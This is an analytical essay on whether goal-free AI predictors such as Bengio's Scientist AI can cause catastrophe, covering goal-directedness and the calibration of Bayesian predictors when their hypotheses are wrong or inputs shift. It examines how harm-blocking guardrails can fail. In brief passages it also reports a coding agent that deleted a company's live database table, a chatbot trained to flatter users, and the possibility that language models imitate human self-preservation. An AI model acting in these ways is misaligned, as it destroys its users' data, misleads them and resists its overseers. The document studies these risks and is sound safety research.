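# Catastrophic harm from capable AI systems that have no goals of their own

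## What it means for an AI system to have no goals

A goal-free AI system is one that is not disposed to steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others. It may know a great deal and answer hard questions well, but nothing in it favours one effect of its answers over another. A program that estimates the chance of rain tomorrow comes close to this, but a chess program does not, because it picks its moves to win.

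Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI is about systems that have goals. The standard worry is that a very capable system pursues something its makers never intended, and resists shutdown because shutdown would get in the way. People can then no longer correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control. If this danger comes from the system's goals, it might be possible to build an intelligent system without it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is probably the most prominent advocate of trying. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a goal-free design called Scientist AI, and argued that an AI system needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals to pose the dangers they describe. Extending that argument to every kind of harm gives the necessity claim, which is that an AI system cannot cause catastrophe unless it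 has goals.

Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the lasting collapse of institutions, with human extinction as the extreme case. Some researchers set a lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, global democratic collapse or a financial loss above $100 billion. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would reach the financial threshold, even if the world were otherwise flourishing. A probability of "catastrophic" harm on that scale therefore includes outcomes that fall outside the definition used here.

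### Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness

Bengio and colleagues break agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

Bengio and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which includes learning, memory and reasoning. Under this definition, it makes sense to describe a system that understands a lot and wants nothing, and their proposal depends on this. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), relies on a rival definition that would cause problems for the proposal. It uses a formal measure of an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Every task in that average comes with a reward to collect, so a system that pursues nothing has no score until someone gives it something to pursue.

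Existing systems suggest that an AI system can be highly capable without having goals, at least in narrow domains. Genewein and colleagues name AlphaGo and AlphaFold as systems with superhuman ability in a single domain. AlphaGo chooses moves that win games of Go, whereas AlphaFold only predicts the shape into which a protein folds.

Affordances are the actions a system is able to take. Bengio and colleagues use locked-in syndrome to illustrate having none, since a fully paralysed person may be very intelligent and still have no way to act on anything. AI systems rarely have no affordances. Even one that runs on an isolated computer has some, because its operators read its output and may act on it. Internet access adds far more than it might seem to, given what human hackers can do and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

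Goal-directedness is hard to define, but Bengio and colleagues offer a test for it. A goal-directed agent breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The rules of chess define both winning and losing, and knowledge of the game doesn't determine which to aim for. A program that tries to lose would need much the same understanding of chess as one that tries to win, so the preference for winning is an arbitrary choice between a goal and its negation. A forecast of rain involves no such choice, because reversing it, so that the program reports 80% where the evidence supports 20%, only makes the forecast worse.

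### A classifier and a language model under the test

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as scans that show a tumour and scans that do not. Suppose that 10% of the scans that look like a given one show a tumour. Training on log likelihood scores the classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right category. If it reports a probability *q* of a tumour for all such scans, its average score is 0.1 × log *q* + 0.9 × log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals the true frequency, 0.1. Bengio and colleagues count this classifier as not goal-directed.

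If the developers give the tumour category double weight, the quantity to maximise becomes 0.2 × log *q* + 0.9 × log(1 − *q*), and the best *q* rises to 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. In general, the classifier reports a true frequency *p* as 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The evidence is the same, but the report now also reflects the developers' judgment that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. That judgment may be sensible, but it is a value that did not come from the data. Bengio and colleagues say that this classifier does have a preference.

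The reweighted classifier has a goal only in a very weak sense. It favours one answer, but it has no model of the hospital, makes no plans, and would output the same 18% whatever the doctors did with it. The paper's own test concerns outcomes in the environment, and on a strict reading this system hardly passes. The example is more useful for showing where goal-directedness begins, and how a tilt towards one answer can appear as a gap between the stated probability and the true one.

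Developers first train a language model on a huge quantity of human writing to predict how each passage continues. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model at this stage is not goal-directed. Developers then train it on examples of requests and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. They usually also apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. After this, the model favours responses that please the raters, even where a person would probably have written something else.

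I class the untuned model as goal-free with some hesitation, and Bengio and colleagues also give reasons to hesitate. People have goals, so a model that imitates their writing imitates agents, and it may continue a text in the manner of someone pursuing an aim that the prompt never mentioned. The successor paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that imitating human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Perhaps an untuned model has no preferred outcome across all the texts it could produce, but the character it is writing at a given moment may well have one.

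### Predictors, posteriors and calibration

A predictor takes a question and its context and returns the probability of an answer. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to be stateless, which means each output depends only on the current query, with no memory of earlier ones. This matters because, according to them, a system needs a lasting record of a goal to pursue it.

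The probabilities are meant to approximate a posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner assigns to hypotheses after seeing the data. The reasoner starts with a prior weight for every hypothesis, multiplies it by how probable that hypothesis made the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Scientist AI's prior gives theories exponentially less weight as they get longer. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. To answer a question, the system averages the predictions of the theories that still fit the data. Suppose two theories have equal priors and fit the data equally well, but one puts the chance that a certain drug causes harm at 80% and the other puts it at zero. The averaged answer is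 40%. A model trained in the ordinary way can settle on either theory and report 80% or zero, with no hint that the other theory exists. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this overconfidence.

A predictor is calibrated when it is right as often as it says. Take all the occasions on which it gave an event a 90% chance, and suppose there were 200 of them. If about 180 of the events happened, the predictor is calibrated at that level. If only 140 happened, it was overconfident, since its "90%" was really worth 70%. Two things follow that are easy to miss:

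- A calibrated predictor is still wrong, and at a known rate. Twenty of those 200 events did not happen.
- Calibration is not the same as being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated and useless.

Bengio and colleagues compare a football pundit who hedges to protect their reputation with a fan who knows nothing but is certain the team with the star player will win. They want low confidence where knowledge is missing and high confidence where the evidence supports it.

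The 2026 paper calls a predictor "honest" when it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, though an honest predictor can still be mistaken. It calls a predictor "disinterested" when it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To keep it disinterested, developers train it without ever selecting one version over another because of what happened after they used its answers. This rules out obvious rewards, and also picking the version whose forecasts turned out most accurate after release, because a version could do well on that measure by nudging events towards its own forecasts.

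A predictor on its own only answers queries. To put it to use, people write a scaffold, which is ordinary code that queries the predictor and acts on the answers. A scaffold can be harmless, like a script that prints a forecast each morning, and it can include a guardrail, a check that withholds answers judged too likely to cause harm. It can also make a goal-free predictor part of a goal-directed system. To do this, the code states a goal in the input text, queries the predictor for what someone with that goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the text, and repeats the query. The loop supplies the goal and the memory that the predictor lacks, while the predictor itself stays the same from one round to the next.

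### Systems that come close, and systems that do not

Systems with no goals, or almost none, are common. A weather model turns measurements into forecasts. A credit score, like the tumour classifier, estimates a probability, in this case that a borrower will miss payments. Protein predictors such as AlphaFold are another example. Programs that generate new molecules vary. One that learns only to produce plausible molecules has no preference among them. If chemists have tuned the program to produce strong binders to a chosen target, it has a tilt like that of the doubled category, but it still doesn't try to get its molecules synthesised.

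More general designs are mainly proposals. One proposal, Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues, pairs a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect to explain observations, with a predictor that uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles an oracle, an AI system whose only function is to answer questions. They say earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed, whereas they want a training process in which preferences are unlikely to develop at all. One essential step is converting raw text into records of who claimed what, and the 2026 paper lists requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm.

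Today's leading models do not qualify as systems without goals. Their developers take a text predictor and train it to follow instructions and earn rewards, and the companies' stated aim, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025, is to build general agents that plan and act on their own. Genewein and colleagues describe one incentive to move in that direction: human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers have reason to build systems that need less of it. When a current model does damage, its goals may have contributed, so the incident is poor evidence of what a goal-free system would do.

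### How much of a goal is a goal

A system can fall anywhere between the weather model and the chess program, and nobody has a good way to measure where. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats goal-directedness as separate from ability, since a model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill. Most of the models it tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were "not fully goal-directed". Those models are well over a year old. The testers also set the goals, so the result is little evidence of whether a model has any of its own.

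*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems. The experiment placed a language-model agent in a two-dimensional grid and compared its route to a target square with the best possible route, while varying the grid's size and the density of obstacles. The researchers also used probes, which are small programs that try to read information out of a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the approximate positions of the agent and the target. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is decent evidence that a model can represent a goal it has been given and act on it, though a grid with a marked target is about the easiest setting in which to look for this.

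Experts disagree about what counts as an AI's own goal. One of the 24 risks in the Delphi study was AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". One panelist quoted a machine-written summary of other comments, in which someone said harm arises because of human values imprinted in the model, "not because AI has its own goals". The panelist thought this view of goals was far too strict, and gave the example of a coding agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. The agent was presumably working through a checklist it had written to serve a larger request, such as moving the data to a new system. The panelist considered the checklist item an AI goal that conflicted with a human one.

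Much of this dispute seems to be about the word "own". Under the symmetry test, a system is goal-directed if it favours some outcomes over others, regardless of where that preference came from. By that test, the coding agent was goal-directed even if all its aims came from its user. Someone who reserves "goal" for aims that originate inside the machine will describe the same event as a tool malfunctioning. I use the symmetry test's sense throughout, because a preference affects a system's behaviour in the same way whatever its origin.

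### Where the goal sits

A goal can sit in the AI system, in the person who uses it, or in the institution that builds or deploys it (leaving aside whether institutions literally have goals). In the credit score example, the model estimates the chance of missed payments and has no preferred outcome. The loan officer may want to close as many deals as possible, and the bank may want to raise its profits. If the bank refuses loans to an entire district, there is a goal behind the refusals, but nobody would find it by examining the model.

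Goals also move between these places. A company that wants people to keep talking to its chatbot can train it to tell them what they like to hear, which turns the company's aim into a disposition of the system. A user who writes a scaffold also puts an aim into the system, but without changing the predictor. Whether the result still counts as goal-free depends on where one draws the system's boundary. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues draw it around the predictor alone. Their safety argument covers harmful goals that arise inside the predictor, but not its honest mistakes, its misuse by people, or the agents that others may build on top of it.

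## Whether a Bayesian predictor stays calibrated when all its hypotheses are wrong

An honest predictor's mistakes are most dangerous when it states them with high confidence, since nothing then prompts a person to hesitate or a guardrail to intervene. Scientist AI guards against overconfidence mainly by averaging over many hypotheses instead of relying on one. This works well only if one of the hypotheses is true. When none is, statisticians call the set misspecified. Misspecification is normal in applied work. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule "are almost never satisfied in practice".

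### With a true hypothesis in the set

Under Bayes' rule, the updating formula given earlier, the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the whole dataset is a sum over hypotheses, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

P(data) = Σ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis) ≥ P(truth) × P(data | truth)

We can score each forecast by its log loss, which is the tumour classifier's logarithmic score, in natural logarithms, with the sign reversed. The inequality then means that, over any amount of data, the predictor's total loss is at most log(1/P(truth)) more than the true hypothesis's total loss.

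If the true hypothesis started with a prior weight of one in a thousand, the predictor's total log loss (using natural logs) can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 6.9. Giving a 1% chance to an event that was practically certain adds 4.6 to this excess. The predictor can therefore make that mistake only once, unless it happens to do better than the true hypothesis on other events by enough to compensate.

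Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove two results in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* If the observations are independent draws from one fixed process, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to one. Without that assumption, they prove a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight. With δ = 0.01, for example, a true theory with a prior weight of one in a thousand has at least a 99% chance of never dropping below one in 100,000. Both results require the true theory to have nonzero prior weight.

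### With no true hypothesis in the set

The inequality also holds for every false hypothesis in the set, so a misspecified predictor still scores nearly as well as its best hypothesis. But that hypothesis may predict poorly, and the inequality does not guarantee that the predictor's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

To see where the posterior ends up, compare two hypotheses at a time:

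log [P(h₁ | data) / P(h₂ | data)] = log [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | h₁) / P(xᵢ | h₂)]

Each observation xᵢ adds one term to the sum, and the average term depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each hypothesis from the truth. This divergence is the average of log [P(x | truth) / P(x | h)] over observations that the true process generates, which is the extra log loss per observation from using h in place of the truth. It is zero only if h and the truth make the same predictions. If h₁'s divergence is smaller by 0.01, then after 10,000 observations the sum is around 100, or odds of about 10⁴³ to one in favour of h₁.

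Berk showed in 1966 that the posterior concentrates in this way on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result, under some technical conditions, to much larger families of hypotheses in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006).

The formula only compares hypotheses with each other. h₁ can be almost certainly better than h₂ even when both are badly wrong, and no term in the posterior would show that they are.

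### A fair coin and two biased models

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) uses a fair coin to show how bad the problem can get. The predictor has only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, and gives each a starting weight of one half. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, with a divergence of about 0.02 per flip, so the predictor should not come to favor either.

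Every head adds log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, to the log-odds of the 60% model, and every tail subtracts the same amount. The log-odds therefore follow a random walk, which tends to move further from zero as the flips accumulate. In about half of all experiments with 10,000 flips of a fair coin, heads and tails differ by 68 or more. With 5,034 heads and 4,966 tails, for example, the log-odds are 68 × 0.405, or about 27.6, which makes the posterior odds more than 900 billion to one in favor of the 60% model.

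Before the first flip, the averaged forecast is 50%, which is correct. After 10,000 flips, it is usually very close to 40% or 60%. The data make the forecast worse, and more data would not help. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior stays between 1% and 99% in 27% of datasets with 1,000 flips, 9% with 10,000, and under 1% with a million.

Exact ties are rare in practice, so they also compare a 42% model with the 60% one. The 42% model is closer to the truth, and its posterior probability approaches 1 as the number of flips grows. But they write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". With 1,000 flips, the 60% model receives more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of datasets.

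A check from outside the posterior, which compares the winning model with the data and not just with its rival, would easily catch this. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time should give about 6,000 heads in 10,000 flips, and 5,034 is nearly 20 standard deviations short, which is enough to reject the model. Such a check is probably harder for a general predictor, because many of the questions it answers have no long record to compare against.

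Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods can produce excessively high probabilities when biologists use them to infer evolutionary trees from genetic sequences. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave a reasonable tree a posterior probability of 0.9999. Most published figures since then have been 100%, and researchers now commonly print only the lower ones. Some of these probabilities must be too high, because different models of how DNA changes, applied to the same data, can give extremely high support to conflicting trees.

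Simulations show similar false certainty. Researchers generated data from a tree in which three species split at the same moment, and computed the probability that each pair was the most closely related. No pair is closer than the others, so most biologists would want each to get a third of the probability, but some datasets gave one pair strong support. Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing models that are all about equally wrong may be a major cause of this false certainty. They demonstrate the mechanism in simple cases, but it is less clear how much it contributes to false certainty about real evolutionary trees.

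### An interval that is too narrow

In the coin example, the posterior settles on a wrong answer. A posterior can also settle on the right answer but be too narrow or too wide, so that it implies the wrong degree of confidence. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives an example of this that is easy to work out numerically.

Suppose a predictor estimates a mean from 100 measurements. It assumes the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 2. With little prior information, its 95% interval extends 1.96/√100 = 0.196 on either side of the sample mean. The sample mean's actual standard deviation is 2/√100 = 0.2. The interval therefore contains the true mean when the sample mean falls within 0.98 of its standard deviations from the true mean, which happens about 67% of the time.

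With 10,000 measurements, the interval and the true error both shrink by a factor of ten, so the coverage is still 67%. If the true standard deviation were 10, the coverage would be about 16%. Misspecification can also make a predictor underconfident. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, the coverage would be almost 100%.

Jewson notes that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally does not fix a misspecified model.

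### When the posterior does not settle on the least wrong hypothesis

A Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses are all wrong does not always concentrate on the closest one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen built a simple problem in which it fails to do so. About half the data points had an x-value spread evenly between −1 and 1 and a y-value that was pure noise around zero. The other half sat exactly at the origin. The hypotheses included the best curve for such data, a flat line at zero, along with polynomials of degree up to 50. Every model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, although the points at the origin had none.

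Ordinary Bayesian averaging badly overfitted 100 such points, and the troublesome points were the ones that lay exactly on the correct line. In the main experiments, which used many separate input variables instead of powers of x, the posterior moved towards increasingly complex models as the data grew. Some versions with a fixed number of inputs eventually recovered, but only after vastly more data than a correct model would need. When Grünwald and van Ommen evened out the noise, the ordinary method worked very well, so the false assumption of even noise seems to have been the cause.

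Their explanation is that the average over hypotheses can predict quite differently from any single hypothesis in it. An average of many wiggly curves can be tight in one place and spread out in another, which no model with constant noise can do. The average therefore gets a better log score than the flat line but predicts y less accurately. So when developers judge a predictor by log loss, a good score does not guarantee good answers to the questions people ask. Grünwald and van Ommen add that whether similar failures occur in real data needs further study.

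### Tempering the likelihood

The remedy they propose is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)^η

Setting η to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and setting it to 0 prevents learning. Values in between make the predictor learn more slowly, as if it had fewer observations, and statisticians call the result a tempered posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm sets η based on how well the tempered posterior would have predicted each data point from the earlier ones. It set η to about 0.4 for the polynomials, and the overfitting largely went away.

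In the example of the mean, tempering with η = 0.25 doubles the width of the interval, which restores the coverage to 95%. In the coin example, tempering cannot add the missing hypothesis. A learning rate of 0.4 reduces the odds from 900 billion to one to about 60,000 to one, which is still absurd for two models that are equally wrong.

Jewson describes several ways to set the learning rate, some of which aim directly at correct coverage under repeated sampling. He also describes methods that replace the likelihood with a loss function less sensitive to outliers. He cites a 2025 result by Agnoletto, Rigon and Dunson, in which tempered posteriors arise from assumptions about only the mean and variance of the data. He points out that a single learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once. A general predictor can be uncertain about an enormous number of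 things, and it probably needs more caution on some than on others.

Tempering would also change what Scientist AI is meant to compute, because its developers define honesty as closeness to the ordinary posterior. A tempered predictor would be needlessly uncertain whenever one of its hypotheses was true. Tempering does not seem to conflict with the rule against selecting predictors by the effects of their answers, since SafeBayes can work entirely on a fixed dataset.

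### The defence from unlimited hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues mainly address misspecification by making the set of hypotheses so large that the truth must be in it. The examples above all used narrow sets. A fair-coin model added to the other two, even with a prior weight of one in a million, would usually overtake both within about a thousand flips.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let hypotheses be causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and give all of them positive prior weight. They require that at least one of these models be correct. In support, they cite the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and conclude that every known scientific model can be written in this form.

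This is a reasonable argument that the set is very large, but it doesn't show that the set contains a correct model. The paper calls a model correct only if it reproduces the true probabilities for everything that the system's variables describe. Newton's mechanics can be expressed but isn't correct in this sense, and neither is any other known scientific model. The argument also has to assume that the world as a whole follows some computable set of rules.

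Even if one of the predictor's hypotheses is true, a prior that favours short theories can leave only a weak guarantee of accuracy. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior weight, a true theory a million bits long has a prior weight of 2^−1,000,000, and the bound on the predictor's excess loss is a million bits. The predictor loses about ten bits each time it gives odds of a thousand to one against something that was practically certain, so the bound allows roughly 100,000 such mistakes before the predictor has caught up with the truth. This is only an upper limit, and shorter theories may predict very well in the meantime.

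### A cautious bound on harm

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead try to make a guardrail safe even while the predictor is unsure which theory is true. They describe a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm, the other estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it adopts the highest estimate, it can never underestimate the danger, but one unreasonable member can block any action.

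A compromise is to use the highest estimate of harm among the theories that remain plausible. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Let P(truth) be the prior weight on the true theory and δ the tolerated failure rate. If α is less than δ × P(truth), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, so the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm. If P(truth) is one in a thousand and δ is 5%, α must be under 0.00005, and the guardrail has to include theories with as little as one twenty-thousandth of that combined weight.

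The paper tests this on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and the player often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that uses the ordinary average. The player chose among 1,024 hypotheses about the payouts, and the true one was always among them, so the experiment shows how caution reduces earnings but does not test what happens when every hypothesis is wrong.

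If the truth has no prior weight, the condition becomes α < 0 and the guarantee no longer holds. In the coin example, suppose heads stands for harm and the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk above 45%. After a typical run of 10,000 flips, one model's weight is far below 1/20,000, so the guardrail drops it. There is an even chance that the 40% model remains, in which case the guardrail approves an action that causes harm half the time. Checking the worst plausible case doesn't prevent this, because the guardrail judges plausibility by posterior weight and has already dropped the other model.

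Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that a full theory of the data will generally be too large to compute with. They suggest that bounds based on partial explanations might remove the need for a single correct model of everything.

### A predictor inside the world it models

A predictor runs on a computer that is part of the world, so it cannot hold a complete running simulation of that world. The simulation would have to include itself in full detail. The 2026 paper mentions that a predictor's place inside the world causes modelling difficulties.

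The true theory may still be short enough to write down, since a short program can describe something enormous and the basic laws of physics may turn out to be brief. But nobody can work out next month's bread price from particle physics. A working predictor has to rely on coarser theories about harvests and shops, all of which are false in some cases. Its set of hypotheses may therefore formally include the true theory even though its calculations never use it.

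Scientist AI cannot average over all hypotheses, so a component called the Explainer proposes a small number of relevant statements for each question, and the predictor averages over those. If the Explainer never proposes a possibility, the average leaves it out, however high its prior probability. The neural network's direct estimates might make up for some of these omissions, but nobody has shown how much.

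Bengio and colleagues propose widening safety margins when the approximation is poor and abstaining when uncertainty is large. This should help with questions on which the predictor's own probabilities are in the middle range. It should help much less with errors like the one in the coin example, where the predictor reports almost no uncertainty about which model is right. Such errors are harder to notice on cases unlike the training data, which the next section covers.

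The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. Its guarantee of caution is only that the predictor will rarely be much more confident than the posterior. With the tolerance set at 0.1, one kind of failure is an answer above 95% to a question on which the posterior is below 90%. If the posterior puts 99% on something false, a predictor that reports 99% passes. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that more computing power makes Scientist AI safer and more accurate, because training has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. That solution is the posterior, so when the posterior is wrong, more computing power would only make the predictor reproduce the error more closely.

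## Whether a predictor stays calibrated far from its training data

A predictor that is calibrated on one set of cases may not be calibrated on another. If a weather service's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time in Norway, we still can't assume they would in Bangladesh. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is later used on.

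The cases that matter most for catastrophe tend to be far from the training data. Events that kill millions of people are rare, so few records of them exist. People also change how they do things after a disaster, so old records are a poor guide to the next one. Many of the questions worth asking a very capable predictor are about things nobody has done before, such as releasing a new organism. A guardrail has the same problem whenever someone proposes an unprecedented action.

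Training also does little to correct errors on such cases. Suppose one query in a million concerns a catastrophe with a true probability of 1%, and the predictor gives it a probability of one in a million. The error adds about 0.08 to the expected log loss on that query, but less than a ten-millionth to the average over all queries, which is too small for any developer to notice.

The guarantee of caution for Scientist AI has a similar gap. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor approaches the posterior on the queries it will receive in use. They prove that the share of queries on which it is much more confident than the posterior shrinks towards zero. They acknowledge that rare queries may get overconfident answers, and compare this to an established scientific theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions. If the predictor is overconfident on one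 query in 100,000, and only one query in a million concerns catastrophe, it could be overconfident on every query about catastrophe.

### An input that never varied in training

The failures in the previous section mostly came from hypothesis sets that did not contain the truth. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can happen even when the set contains a good hypothesis.

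Consider a predictor that estimates the depth of a flood in metres from two inputs:

depth = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

Here x₁ is rainfall and x₂ is a spare sensor channel that read zero in every training record. The predictor has to learn the weights w₁ and w₂. Suppose the true depth is x₁, and the data have fixed w₁ at 1. The prior for w₂ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

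Since x₂ was always zero, w₂ never affected a prediction, and every value of w₂ fits the data equally well:

P(w₂ | data) ∝ P(data | w₂) × P(w₂) ∝ P(w₂)

The posterior for w₂ is therefore the same as the prior. A million more records would not change it if x₂ were zero in all of them.

Ordinary training picks a single set of weights, usually roughly the one with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) fit. In this example the MAP fit sets w₂ to 0, because the prior peaks there.

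Now suppose the spare channel picks up electrical noise and reads 3 on a day when rainfall is 1. The fitted model ignores the noise and correctly predicts 1 metre. The Bayesian predictor averages max(0, 1 + 3w₂) over the prior. The quantity 1 + 3w₂ has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 3, so the average is

1 × Φ(1/3) + 3 × φ(1/3) ≈ 1.76 metres,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. If the channel reads 10, the average rises to about 4.5 metres.

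The maximum causes the problem, because a negative w₂ can then lower the forecast by at most a metre, while a positive one can raise it without limit. Without the maximum, positive and negative values of w₂ would cancel out and the average would stay at 1 metre. Neural networks commonly use this same operation, and Izmailov and colleagues note that models linear in their weights typically don't have this problem.

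They also prove, more generally, that in neural networks with normal priors on the first layer, the same thing happens with any weighted sum of inputs that stayed constant in training, even if the individual inputs varied.

A Bayesian average can be much less accurate than a single fitted model on images unlike the training data. Izmailov and colleagues compared the two using a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They approximated the Bayesian average with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior over a network's weights. The Bayesian average beat the fitted model by over 5 percentage points on ordinary test images, but on heavily pixelated images it got 44% right, against 69% for the fitted model.

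Those figures measure accuracy, but the results for calibration are more mixed. On a smaller network, the Bayesian average was usually better calibrated than the fitted model, but worse under some distortions, including the heaviest pixelation. To test another kind of shift, the researchers trained networks on images with ten added pixels that gave away the right answer, then tested them on images without those pixels. One type of network got 64% right with Bayesian averaging and 49% with a single fit.

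Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs barely varied. The prior helped considerably with noisy images, but the Bayesian average still did worse than the fitted model on photographs with altered contrast. The prior also brought no real improvement on the test with the misleading pixels.

Keeping these weights small is a good idea only if the unvarying input is irrelevant, and we can't tell from the data whether it is. Suppose x₂ instead measures water released from a dam whose gates stayed shut throughout the training period, and each unit released adds a metre to the flood. With rainfall of 1 and a release of 3, the true depth is 4 metres. The fitted model predicts 1 metre, with no allowance for the dam's effect. The Bayesian average of 1.76 metres is also too low, but the Bayesian predictor gives a 25% chance of a flood deeper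 than 3 metres, which might be enough to persuade people to move. An unprecedented hazard is probably more like the dam than the noisy channel.

Scientist AI would not necessarily behave like these networks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they want a distribution over causal theories, whereas most earlier work put a distribution over a network's weights. Their preference for short theories should favour leaving out an input that explains nothing, which would help with the noisy channel. The same preference could make the dam case worse, because a theory in which released water adds to the flood is longer than one that omits this effect. The longer theory would start with less weight, and these training records can't change the ratio between the two theories' weights. A general predictor would do better on the dam case because its training data would include information about other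 dams. For a hazard with nothing closely similar in the data, its estimate would depend heavily on the prior.

### Calibration on distorted and unfamiliar data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of calibration under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers in several ways, including approximate Bayesian methods, and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They grouped the answers by confidence, compared the confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps.

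On the small photographs, an ordinary network had a median gap of about 13 percentage points across the distorted test sets, and a gap of about 29 points or more on a quarter of them. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks (an ensemble) cut these figures to about 4 and 11 points. Ensembles did best on most measures, though every method got worse as the shift grew. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion.

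Ovadia and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence using held-out examples from the same source as the training data. It worked well on undistorted images, but on distorted ones the median gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 points, and a quarter of the gaps were at least 18 points. In a test on advertising data with scrambled categories, the adjusted network gave worse probabilities than the original. Good calibration on a familiar test set is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar data.

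The methods did worse on entirely unfamiliar inputs. After training on handwritten digits, most were highly confident about images that were not digits. In another test, the researchers trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on DNA from those classes mixed with DNA from 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

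These were small classifiers from 2019, and most of the distortions were artificial, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current language models. A language model is trained on far more varied data, so fewer of its inputs should have stayed constant throughout training. But broad training data doesn't help with an event that has never happened anywhere.

### How many safe trials it takes to show that a failure is rare

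Developers might hope to show by testing that a system almost never fails. The number of tests this takes follows from a short calculation.

If the chance of failure on each independent trial is p, the chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

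When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system that passes 3,000 trials without a failure probably fails less than once in a thousand. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or more than eight years at a thousand trials a day. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

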